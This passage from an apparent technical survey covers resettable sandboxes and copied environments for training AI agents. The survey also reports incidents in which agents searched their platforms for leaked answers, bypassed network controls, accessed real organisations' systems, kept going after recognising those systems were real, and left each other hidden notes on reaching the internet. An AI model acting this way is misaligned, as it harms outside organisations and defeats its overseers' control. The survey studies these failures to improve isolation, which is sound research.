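Timing also matters because a request that begins before a reset may finish after it. The system therefore blocks new requests and waits for current ones to finish before it switches to the clean data. In 100 stress tests, this procedure never mixed old and new state, while switching immediately mixed them every time. These tests check only the timing of the switch and wouldn't detect a writable file or service missing from the list. Yan, Jiao and colleagues call for trials with a wider range of tasks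 that change data.

For coding tasks, *SWE-MiniSandbox* uses no containers. It gives each agent a private directory with its own copy of the repository and Python packages, and uses Linux kernel features to hide files outside that directory. Storage fell from 295 GB to 13.5 GB for about 50,000 tasks from the SWE-smith collection, and from 605 GB to 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified. Preparing an environment took 23 to 24 seconds instead of 89 to 91.

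Training without containers worked about as well as training with them. The paper used reinforcement learning to train three pairs of models, one model in each pair with containers and one without, and tested all of them in the standard container system. The gains ranged from 3.4 to 4.8 percentage points without containers and from 3.0 to 4.6 with them, and the two models in a pair never differed by more than 0.4 points.

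The savings depend on tasks that need little special setup. Only about 20,000 of the SWE-smith tasks passed their tests after the default installation, and the others were dropped from training. The sandboxes also share some system directories and a Python installation. Unless those are read-only, one agent's change could affect every other agent on the machine.

### Returning to a snapshot

A snapshot saves the whole state of the sandbox, so nobody has to list what an agent might change there. The difficulty is saving files and running programs together. If a system restores the files but leaves a Python program running, the program may still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists. If the system restores only the program, the program's memory may refer to files that the agent has since rewritten.

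DeltaBox saves the files and the running program together. It saves the files by freezing the current layer of changes and putting an empty layer on top, so it can restore them by switching back to the frozen layer. It saves the program by keeping a paused copy in memory, from which it can quickly start another. When it restores a state, it switches the files before letting the program run.

Dong and colleagues report that DeltaBox rolls back in 1.86 milliseconds on average. If the paused copy is no longer in memory, DeltaBox restores the program from disk in 9.29 milliseconds. Saving a state takes 10.83 milliseconds but does not delay the agent, because it happens while the model generates its next action. Two systems that save entire virtual machines took 425 and 644 milliseconds to restore the same kind of workload. Copying the files back and repeating the agent's earlier actions took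 14.2 seconds, and the copying accounted for only 4% of that time.

These speeds matter most when an agent tries several paths from the same point. In one such search on SWE-bench, saving and restoring states took 39% to 51% of total time with older methods and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. For ordinary training, DeltaBox can start up to 64 rollouts from one prepared state, at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. Developers can also save a deliberately messy state and start rollouts from it.

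A rollback this fast removes most of the computing argument against resetting, provided that everything the agent can affect is inside the snapshot.

### Answers in the starting state

Even a reset that works perfectly can leave the answer where every attempt can find it. Many coding tasks come from real bugs that someone has already fixed. If the trainer's copy of the repository includes later commits, its history contains the fix, and each reset restores it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists code history and public websites among the common places where agents find answers they should not have.

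Building an environment can also leave answers behind in it. At DeepSeek, agents build many of the environments in which other agents train. Huang and colleagues explain that the company uses separate accounts for building and training, and removes leftover data before saving an environment, to keep reference solutions out of it. DeepSeek also runs short, self-contained tasks in reused containers, for which the paper describes only "best-effort cleanup".

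DeepSeek's agents looked for such leftovers. They searched the sandbox platform's files and communication channels for answers, and searched outside the sandbox for existing versions of the code they were supposed to write. One attempt to get around the platform's protections damaged a file system and forced it to shut down. DeepSeek has since restricted access to files, internal channels and outside networks, but Huang and colleagues say these controls address only part of the problem. They also warn that checking the final output cannot reliably show whether the agent solved the task as intended.

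Leaked answers also affect published test scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects the model's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. An improved check found three more cases in which a single agent had reached a solution in an unintended way, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, the check found 11 such cases. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight of them, so access to a leaked answer doesn't prove that an agent needed it.

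### Services outside the sandbox

Deleting a sandbox has no effect on a service that the agent reached over the network. Developers try to block such access, but a sandbox labelled as blocked may still have it. In one check at Amazon, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet, because the software, Sandman, had applied the label without installing the block. Sandman now applies the label only if it also installs the blocking rules.

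Two disclosures in 2026 showed how much damage agents can do outside a sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after recognizing that the systems were real, while a newer internal model stopped when it saw evidence that they were.

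At OpenAI, the models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. During cybersecurity evaluations in July, they compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In both companies' cases, resetting the sandbox could not repair the affected organizations' systems, so the organizations had to repair them themselves.

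### When a leak gives an agent influence over later attempts

A leaked answer makes the reward misleading, because the trainer credits the agent with work it did not do. Training will then favour searching for answers. But if the answer is in the repository's original history, the agent cannot use that history to influence later attempts, because each reset restores the same history whatever the agent did.

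Influence requires that the agent can change something, that the change survives the reset, and that a later attempt encounters it. The leaks discussed so far differ in this respect:

| What survives the reset | Can it spoil a reward? | Can an agent use it to affect later attempts? |
|---|---|---|
| The real fix in the repository's history | Yes | No |
| Answers that people have posted online | Yes | Only if agents can add to them |
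| Leftovers in a badly cleaned grading sandbox | Yes | Yes, if a later patch goes to the same sandbox |
| Notes in a service that sandboxes share | Yes | Yes |

Agents can unintentionally leave information for later agents. Anthropic has noticed that some commercial websites turn search queries into permanent public pages, so later agents can find what earlier ones searched for.

The clearest case of a leak that did both happened at OpenAI. Its models' sandboxes could install software from a package service inside the company, and resetting a sandbox did not reset that service. In May 2026, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other notes there, some of which explained how to reach the internet. OpenAI found that severe cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more frequent as a training run went on. In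 July the company rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, but by 8 July agents had found a new way to leave them.

It is less obvious why training would encourage an agent to help others. Under GRPO, an agent that helps another attempt in the same group succeed lowers its own advantage. In the earlier example, three of eight attempts fixed the bug, and each success had an advantage of +1.29. If one successful agent leaves a note that lets a fourth attempt succeed, the group's average reward rises from 0.375 to 0.5 and the note-writer's advantage falls to +1.00.

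Notes can still help agents in other ways. An agent that asks for help may get an answer while its own attempt is running, and an agent that reads old notes may score higher than one that doesn't. Every attempt trains the same model, so rewarding either habit makes the model use the service more. The notes become more useful as more agents read and write them.

OpenAI instead believes that the behaviour began with habits the models carried over from training in which agents were allowed to work together, and that an agent would often leave the first note as a memory aid for itself. The rise during training therefore doesn't prove that the models learned to help later attempts, but it does show that fresh sandboxes had not removed the opportunity to do so. Evaluation runs do not normally update the model, so notes left during the July evaluations could spread methods and spoil scores, but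 could not shape the model through its rewards.

Developers can test for this kind of leak by leaving a harmless marker in one attempt and checking whether later attempts can find it, much as Amazon did with its grading sandboxes. If the marker turns up in a shared service, they can make the service read-only for agents, give each sandbox its own copy, or reset the service along with the sandbox.

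## The cost of building worlds that can be reset

A developer can easily reset a coding sandbox because a repository is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. An online shop or an airline's booking system runs on someone else's computers, so the developer cannot return it to an earlier state. To train an agent on such a system with resets, the developer first has to build a copy of it.

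Developers can let agents practise on live websites instead, but they can't control the conditions there. *WebHarbor* (2026), a project that built copies of 153 websites, found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on live sites. Changes to websites had made 22% of the tasks obsolete in WebVoyager, another live-site test. *Weblica* (2026) attributes unstable training in an earlier live-site project to timeouts and bot detection. Developers also can't undo an agent's mistakes on a live site.

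### What a copy has to contain

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft copies a web application. People record themselves using the original, and a coding agent turns the recordings into a site with its own pages, server and database. The first version usually has missing steps and buttons that don't work. People report these faults and the agent fixes them, typically over three to five rounds.

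The copy then needs data. Microsoft's email application contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with project threads and calendar invitations that are consistent with each other. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills its copies mainly with real records from sources such as ESPN and Stack Exchange. A shop also needs products that the agent should not buy, because finding the right kettle is trivial if there is only one. Resetting the copy restores its original database, which takes *WebHarbor*'s system 6.7 seconds on average.

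Outside services need substitutes too. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) copies small apps that run inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat and replaces their network requests with a local database. If the task involves a customer, a language model usually plays the customer.

Finally, the copy needs a grader. Developers can inspect a copy's database, which they can't do on a live site. Microsoft's grader compares the database before and after an attempt, and a language model judges whether the changes match the task. Checking the database is more reliable than judging from the screen. When Cao and colleagues tested their best agent on 149 copied apps, a model that judged the attempts visually passed 71.8% of them, while code that checked the apps' internal data passed 49.0%.

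Code can be wrong as well. Cao and colleagues give the example of ordering a beef burger without onions, with the reward

r = αB + (1 − α)N,

where B is 1 if the cart contains a burger, N is 1 if it contains no onions, and each is otherwise 0. With α = 0.5, a burger with onions earns half marks. But an empty cart also earns half marks, because it contains no onions. Graders can also break down. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a painting project whose scoring software returned zero whenever it timed out, so the trainer treated its own faults as bad paintings until the developer excluded those attempts.

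### What developers pay

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment suppliers in early 2026. Several put the price of a task, meaning an instruction and its grader, at $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000. One of Epoch's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a close copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

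One copied application can support hundreds of tasks. If each copy is used for 200 tasks, a $20,000 website copy adds $100 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 product copy adds $1,500. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies and that developers reuse them for later models. At $20,000 each, 200 copies would cost $4 million.

These prices are far higher than the cost of the resets themselves. If a trainer pays $1,000 for a task and uses it for 320 attempts, the task costs about $3 per attempt, while creating a sandbox costs about a tenth of a cent. Resets account for only part of the $3, because an agent training on a live system would still need tasks and graders. Resets add the cost of copying the system, which is small for a public code repository and large for Slack.

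In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

Investment continued in the second half of 2026. In July, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported on one environment supplier's funding. In October, another supplier raised money to pay professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). The same month, the training company micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments. These sums show strong demand, but not whether the price of a task has changed.

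### Do cheap tasks waste computing?

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that developers should pay more for tasks because training on a poor one wastes expensive compute. Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments, so it would profit if developers agreed.

Their calculation starts with the August 2025 price of the model Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens. They treat this as the income a developer gives up when it uses its chips for training instead of serving customers. Attempts at difficult tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, and lengths were growing fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. With 64 attempts at each task, one training run would cost

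500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480 per task.

If the developer used the task in five runs, the total would be $2,400. Erdil and colleagues therefore predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Mechanize's price of $7.50 per attempt looks high for late 2026. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) ran four coding agents on 300 web tasks, at costs ranging from $166 ($0.55 per task) with GPT-6.1 Sol to $689 ($2.30 per task) with Qwen 3.8 Max Prime. The comparison is rough, because web tasks may need fewer tokens than the long software projects Mechanize has in mind. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Falling prices help less in training, where developers usually work on their newest and most capable models.

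A group size of 64 is reasonable for hard tasks. The groups of eight described earlier would cut the cost of a run from $480 to $60. But if a model succeeds in only 2% of its attempts, a group of eight has a 15% chance of containing at least one success, which GRPO requires, compared with 73% for a group of 64. Several of Epoch's interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

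The figure of five runs per task is harder to check. A website copy can last for years, but individual tasks become too easy. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. GPT-6 Astra already passes 87% of *WebHarbor*'s test tasks when it works through the browser, which means many of those tasks would teach it little.

The table changes one of Mechanize's assumptions at a time:

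| Assumption changed | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $96 | $480 |
| Groups of eight | $60 | $300 |
| $2.30 per attempt | $147 | $735 |
| $0.55 per attempt | $35 | $177 |

Other estimates vary even more. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the computing cost of training on a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, and a reader replied that this was too low by a factor of 10 to 100.

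Even at $177, a broken task wastes more money than an hour of human checking would cost, so Mechanize is right that developers should care about quality. But that doesn't mean they should spend about as much on a task as on the computing. Erdil and colleagues assume that cheap tasks are poor, but whether they are depends on how well AI agents can build them.

### Letting agents build the environments

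Agents already build coding environments in large numbers. Kourabi and Patel describe a typical method, used for the dataset SWE-rebench, which starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model reads each repository and writes installation instructions, and then software runs the tests with and without the change. A task is valid only if at least one test fails before the change, those tests pass afterwards, and nothing else breaks. After filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5% of the original number. Two reports on new models describe similar methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports 50,000 verified environments, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000.

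Unusual software is harder to install. *EnvAgent* (2026) tested a team of agents on 54 repositories of scientific code. The team produced a working environment for 36 to 49 of them, depending on the model, while simpler agents managed 20 to 28.

*Tev* (2026) takes automation further. Coding agents write a generator program once, developers review the code, and the program produces as many different environments as they want. The median environment takes 30 seconds of processor time to produce. Mechanize warns about this kind of mass production. Tasks from one generator may all exercise the same few skills.

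Copied websites still need human attention. In a pilot of 26 sites built by agents, *WebHarbor*'s reviewers found visual defects in 13 and broken or shallow functions in 14. Coding models sometimes report building functions that do not exist. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) gives this as one reason for cloning each of its 137 websites eight times. *Gym-Anything* (2026) has a second agent audit the first agent's work, using evidence such as screenshots and logs. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copied websites were too buggy to be useful.

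*WebHarbor* relied on people for this checking. Its 57 volunteers took about five months to finish the 153 sites, and each site went through two or three reviews of one to two hours. That is two to six hours per site, or $200 to $600 at $100 an hour. The estimate leaves out the time spent directing the coding agents and the cost of running them, but it suggests that a simple website copy doesn't have to cost $20,000.

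### How copies compare with live sites

Agents trained on copies of live systems have done at least as well on the live systems as agents trained there directly. After training in Cao and colleagues' copied apps, an agent completed 42.3% of 149 tasks in the real apps, compared with 40.9% for an agent trained in the real apps and 36.9% for the starting model. The two trained agents differed by only two tasks, so they are best regarded as equal. But the copies responded ten times faster and saved over $28,000 per pass through the training tasks, partly because they didn't need a commercial model as the judge.

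*WebHarbor* found a larger advantage for copies. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on copies and compared it with one trained on live sites from the same starting point and with the same learning method. The model trained on copies scored 81.2% on WebVoyager and 70.4% on Online-Mind2Web, against 74.1% and 67.0% for the model trained on live sites. None of WebVoyager's 15 sites was among the copies used for training. However, the two models practised different tasks, and only the copies offered much practice with logins and purchases. The scores for the model trained on live sites also come from an earlier paper, and the live sites may have changed since.

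Awadallah and colleagues built copies of four websites and added practice on them to a model's training. The model's success rate on the live sites rose from 73.4% to 83.4%. Without this practice, the model had trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, so the result shows that practice on the copies helped, but not that it helped as much as practice on the live sites would have.

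Scores on copies are still a poor estimate of scores on live sites. Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 percentage points higher on *WebHarbor*'s copies than on the corresponding live sites, although their ranking stayed the same. Some of the gap comes from live tasks that had become impossible, and some may come from difficulties that the copies lack.

Many such difficulties arise because things change while the agent is working. In a real shop, another customer may buy the last kettle as the agent compares prices, and in a shared document, a colleague may rewrite the paragraph the agent is about to edit. *WebHarbor*'s copies don't reproduce changing content, personalized pages or access restrictions, and they replace live tickers and interactive maps with simpler versions.

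Developers can restore some of the real-world conditions that resettable environments leave out. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its generated sites. Microsoft's inbox gives the agent an account with a history. A developer could also limit how many requests an agent may send per minute, or write a program that edits files as a colleague would. These additions take engineering time, and random ones make attempts harder to compare.

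A more detailed copy would not give an agent's actions lasting consequences, because the reset removes them. An agent that books the wrong flight in a copy loses some reward, and then the reset erases the booking. The agent never has to handle the refund dispute or work with an account that the airline has suspended.

### Simulated customers

Two studies measured how well language models stand in for customers on τ-bench, a test of airline and retail customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 problems to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

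The simulated customers were easier to help. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated customers often gave their name, email address and order number at once, while people tended to begin with a vague request. Such details can greatly affect whether an agent succeeds. In a calendar environment described by the Agentic AI Foundation, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave exact calendar identifiers and about 40% when it described the calendars in ordinary language.

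Making a simulated customer more realistic is hard. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The automatic grader also disagreed with the customers. When the grader failed a conversation, the customer considered the conversation successful 70.6% of the time, and when the grader passed one, the customer considered it a failure or only a partial success 33% of the time. The customers may have overlooked some errors, and audits have found faults in τ-bench itself. Even so, an agent trained on this reward would learn to satisfy the grader in many cases where the customer was unhappy.

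In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers can also make an agent look worse. They grouped 18 retail tasks by how often an agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts. Some of this may be chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

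The simulated customers also represented some groups worse than others. The average gap between results with simulated and real customers was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a developer relying on the simulation would misjudge the agent's performance more for the second group. The agent also succeeded less often with that group, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%.

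In both studies, people played assigned roles, had none of their own money at stake, and did not come back a week later to complain about the same order.

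## How resets change the amount of experience an agent needs

Resets also affect how much practice an agent needs. The clearest measurements come from robot learning, where researchers have tried to use few resets because a person often has to do each one by hand. They measure interaction efficiency, which is how much an agent learns per step in the environment, and reset efficiency, which is how much it learns per reset. A longer reset interval (the number of steps between resets) means fewer resets for the same amount of practice, but the agent usually learns less from each step.

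### Why learning stalls

In 2021, Sharma, Xu and colleagues used a standard learning method to train a simulated cheetah to run across an endless plain and a simulated fish to reach a target. They lengthened the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000, and both animals learned far less at the long intervals.

The cheetah's trouble came from the learning method, which estimates the value of each state partly from its estimate for the next one. A very long episode creates a very long chain of these estimates, which makes learning unstable. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps, without resetting anything, largely solved the problem. The same change did not solve the fish's problem. Once the fish reaches its target, it must swim away before it can practise reaching it again, whereas the cheetah can keep improving its stride indefinitely.

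In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) saw an agent linger in this way in a task where it had to catch a hanging ball in a cup. Without resets, the agent caught the ball and kept it in the cup, because holding it there earned the maximum reward at every step. When the researchers later started the agent with the ball below the cup, it could not catch the ball. Holding on to the ball would be right for an agent judged by its lifetime reward, but it kept this agent from getting the practice it needed at catching.

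Lingering can also slow learning without stopping it. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes an example with two states, i and j, where the agent can stay put or move to the other. The agent begins by spending 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. Training first makes it stay in i more often, so it visits j less and learns more slowly what to do there. The time it spends in j falls to as little as one part in ten million, and the average reward stays flat for millions of steps.

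Other agents drift away from the states that matter without frequent resets. Sharma, Xu and colleagues mapped where robots spent their time with and without frequent resets. The resets kept the robots near the starting positions and the goals. Without them, a gripper that was supposed to carry a mug to a target drifted towards the corners of the table, and a walking robot wandered away from its goals.

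The worst outcome is an irreversible state, which the agent cannot leave by any available action. For example, a robot arm can push a puck out of its own reach, and every later attempt then fails until the next reset. Suppose an untrained robot has a 5% chance of doing this in each task. With a reset after every 4 tasks, the puck is within reach at the start of 93% of tasks on average. With a reset after every 32 tasks, this falls to 50%, so half of the robot's practice is useless.

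### Teaching the agent to undo its work

A robot can do some of the resetting itself. Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies side by side: a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that tries to return to the start. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The system looks up Q_reset(s, a), the reset policy's estimate of how well it could get back after that action. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this is a probability.
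3. If the estimate is above a threshold, Q_min, the robot takes the action. If not, the system cancels the action and the reset policy takes over early.
4. At the end of the attempt, the reset policy tries to return to the start, and the forward policy then tries the task again.
5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the system asks for a hard reset, which a person would have to carry out on a real robot.

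In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. On a simulated puck-pushing task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than training with a hard reset after every attempt, but it eventually earned the same reward with half as many hard resets. On a task with a cheetah running on a cliff, it used about a tenth as many hard resets and earned much more reward. Because the method cancelled risky actions, the cheetah wasted less practice at the bottom of the cliff.

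The method cannot prevent every accident, because an agent has to experience a fall, or something like it, before it can learn to predict one. Eysenbach and colleagues also count all hard resets equally, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Returning all the way to the start can also waste practice, because early in training the agent rarely succeeds from there. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, instead let the agent choose an easier place to begin. Their method, VaPRL, picks a starting point C(g) for each goal g by the rule

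C(g) = the state s nearest to the usual start for which V(s, g) ≥ ε.

V(s, g) is the agent's estimate of how well it can reach g from s, and ε is a fixed threshold. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the agent estimates its chance of delivering a mug at 0.9 from 5 cm away from the goal, 0.6 from 10 cm and 0.1 from the usual start. It moves the mug to the 10 cm position, the farther of the two that meet the threshold, attempts the delivery from there, and then picks another goal. If no state meets the threshold, it uses the one with the highest estimate. As the agent improves, more distant states meet the threshold, until it is practising from the usual start.

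VaPRL trains a single policy to reach both the goal and the chosen starting points. It reuses each recorded step as practice for several other goals and takes candidate starting points from a few demonstrations.

In simulation, VaPRL needed 500 to 1,000 times fewer resets than conventional training, and fewer than 20 in total. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues estimate that each interval between resets corresponds to several hours of training. VaPRL did better than conventional training at moving a mug and matched it at closing a door, even though it spent half its practice opening the door again. But the method assumes that the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

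In a separate test on the mug task, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues had the simulator place the agent directly at the starting points VaPRL had chosen. This worked better than resetting to the usual start or to random positions, so the choice of starting states explains at least part of VaPRL's gain. A developer who can easily reset the environment could use the same starting states, so VaPRL's success does not mean that resets are harmful.

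### Where reset-free methods failed

EARL, the 2021 benchmark by Sharma, Xu and colleagues, tested these methods on six simulated robot tasks. The reset-free methods got a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, and the comparison agent got one roughly a thousand times as often. Three of the tasks score success from 0 to 1:

| Training method | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
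| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rare resets, no special method | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and reset policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward policy and one that seeks unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The reset-free methods did well on the mug and the door but almost never inserted the peg, while the agent with frequent resets always inserted it. Frequent resets also gave the best final scores on the other three tasks, which involved a kitchen, a light bulb and a walking robot.

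Practice without resets had one advantage in the mug task. When the researchers tested the agents from starting positions all over the table, the score of the agent trained with frequent resets fell by 37.4%, compared with 14.3% for the agent with forward and reset policies and 2% for VaPRL. Agents that had to continue from wherever they ended up had practised in more of those positions. This result comes from a single task that the reset-free methods could already solve.

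### Large robot models

The agents in these experiments learned from scratch, apart from a few demonstrations. Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models have already learned from large collections of demonstrations, so they might handle a messy table better. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, in a physics simulator.

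The benchmark has 16 tasks that involve putting an object on a receptacle, four in each of four scenes. Each task lasts 80 steps. With a reset interval of 80, the simulator rearranges the scene before every task. At longer intervals, each new task begins with whatever the previous one left on the table. After training, Wu and colleagues tested the models on single tasks from fresh starts:

| Steps between resets | Tasks between resets | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
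|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 320 | 4 | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 | 32 | 0% | 2% |

Pretraining caused part of the difficulty. The pretraining demonstrations usually began with the arm in a fixed position, so the models did worse when a task began with the arm wherever the last task had left it. A robot can return its arm to the fixed position without human help. Doing this at every task change raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points at the 320-step interval and by 10 points at the 2,560-step interval. Wu and colleagues kept this arm reset in all their later experiments.

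The objects were a harder problem. Success during training peaked just after each reset and then declined as objects scattered and eventually left the arm's reach. Resetting more often early in training helped. SpatialVLA succeeded 40% of the time when the environment was reset every 320 steps for the first 600,000 steps and every 2,560 steps after that, compared with 14% when it was reset every 2,560 steps throughout. In layouts the model had not seen in training, the figures were 32% and 8%.

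The best results came from resetting scenes that the robot could not recover. At each change of task, a program checked whether any object had fallen off the table or out of reach, and reset the scene if so. This raised SpatialVLA's success from 14% to 64%, close to the 65% it had reached with a reset before every task. The 64% run kept the regular reset every 2,560 steps, but a version without it improved steadily too. These two versions also did best when Wu and colleagues allowed every method 1,000 resets, so the check improved reset efficiency as well as interaction efficiency.

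Learned resets, by contrast, did not help. Wu and colleagues adapted the idea from *Leave no Trace* by having SpatialVLA practise putting each object back on the table, but it did no better than with regular resets alone. Putting an object back was as hard to learn as the original task, and the robot could still knock things out of reach while practising. Adding a task that deliberately moved objects around stopped the model from learning anything.

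Training with fewer resets did produce more robust models at the 320-step interval. Wu and colleagues trained both models for 2.9 million steps with intervals of 80 and 320, and tested them in layouts where objects touched or overlapped and in scenes where objects had fallen at random:

| Model and test scene | Trained with a reset every 80 steps | Trained with a reset every 320 steps |
|---|---|---|
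| OpenVLA, overlapping objects | 55.4% | 59.3% |
| OpenVLA, random clutter | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| SpatialVLA, overlapping objects | 55.2% | 64.3% |
| SpatialVLA, random clutter | 51.2% | 55.0% |

The gap was larger when the robot had to do four tasks in a row without a reset. Both kinds of training gave similar results on the first task. On the second task, in sequences the models had practised, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training with the longer interval and 26% with the shorter one, while SpatialVLA succeeded 33% and 18% of the time. By the fourth task, the longer interval had nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's. The pattern was similar in sequences the models had not practised.

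It is unclear how much of this benefit requires persistence. The models trained with a reset before every task saw objects in only 16 fixed positions, never touching each other, while the others also practised with objects left where earlier tasks had put them. Wu and colleagues did not test whether resetting the scene to a cluttered layout before every task would work as well. Their test also covered only four tasks, the same number as between resets in the 320-step training, so it doesn't show how the models would perform over a whole day.

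At the 2,560-step interval, the models learned almost nothing without extra help. The most effective help was the check for lost objects, which read the objects' positions directly from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate those positions from camera images.

### Why the choice of starting state matters

The theory of reinforcement learning explains why a good choice of starting state can save so much practice. Kakade and Langford describe a row of n positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Two of the agent's three actions move it left and one moves it right. If it begins at the left-hand end and acts at random, it needs an average of

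3(2ⁿ − n − 1)

steps to reach the goal. That is about 3,000 steps for 10 positions, 3 million for 20 and more than 10¹⁵ for 50. Until the agent reaches the goal, it has no reward to learn from. But if it could restart from random positions along the row of 50, about one restart in 150 would put it next to the goal and take it there on its first step.

Kakade and Langford therefore propose restarting from a distribution μ that covers the states more evenly than the real starting-state distribution, ρ. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a measure of how well μ suits a task, the distribution mismatch coefficient. For the best policy, it is

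the largest value, over all states s, of d(s) / μ(s),

where d(s) is roughly the share of time that the best policy spends in s when it starts from ρ, and μ(s) is the share of training attempts that begin in s. If the best policy spends 10% of its time at a doorway and 1% of training attempts begin there, the ratio for the doorway is 10. A small coefficient means that training covers the important states well. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) explains that several methods come with performance guarantees if this coefficient has a limit. When restarts are possible only from one fixed state, on the other hand, standard policy-gradient methods can learn very slowly, as *Curious Explorer* (2021) points out.

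A policy that is perfect in every state is best from any start, but a model with limited capacity has to perform worse in some states to perform better in others. Kakade and Langford warn that, when μ is broad, the model that does best on average from μ may do poorly from the starts that matter in deployment.

Returning to a particular state also helps an agent check its estimate of an action's value, which depends on what tends to happen next. A single run shows one outcome, and the agent may never see the same state again. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies agents that can reset to any state they have already visited. Such an agent can repeat the action from the same state many times and average the results.

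Mhammedi and colleagues prove that resets make some problems learnable under much weaker assumptions than the best earlier guarantees required. The learner still needs a set of candidate value functions that includes the correct one, and the environment must not keep producing entirely new kinds of state. The trained policy runs without resets. However, their most general algorithm takes too much computation to be practical, and a faster one requires stronger assumptions. The proofs don't establish how many steps resets would save a language agent.

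Learning without resets is possible in theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour give algorithms for an agent that sees only part of its environment and is never reset. The algorithms use a "homing" strategy, a sequence of actions after which the agent's position depends less on where it began. Moving at random for long enough can do this. If each run of the strategy halves the influence of the starting point, ten runs reduce it to less than a thousandth.

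The agent then tests its policies from this approximate starting point. But Even-Dar and colleagues' bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the time the best policy needs to get close to its long-run average reward. They also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, which excludes irreversible mistakes.

### Restarting language agents in mid-task

Language agents in sandboxes can return to earlier states far more easily than robots can. Some training methods use this ability to find out which of an agent's actions determined the outcome.

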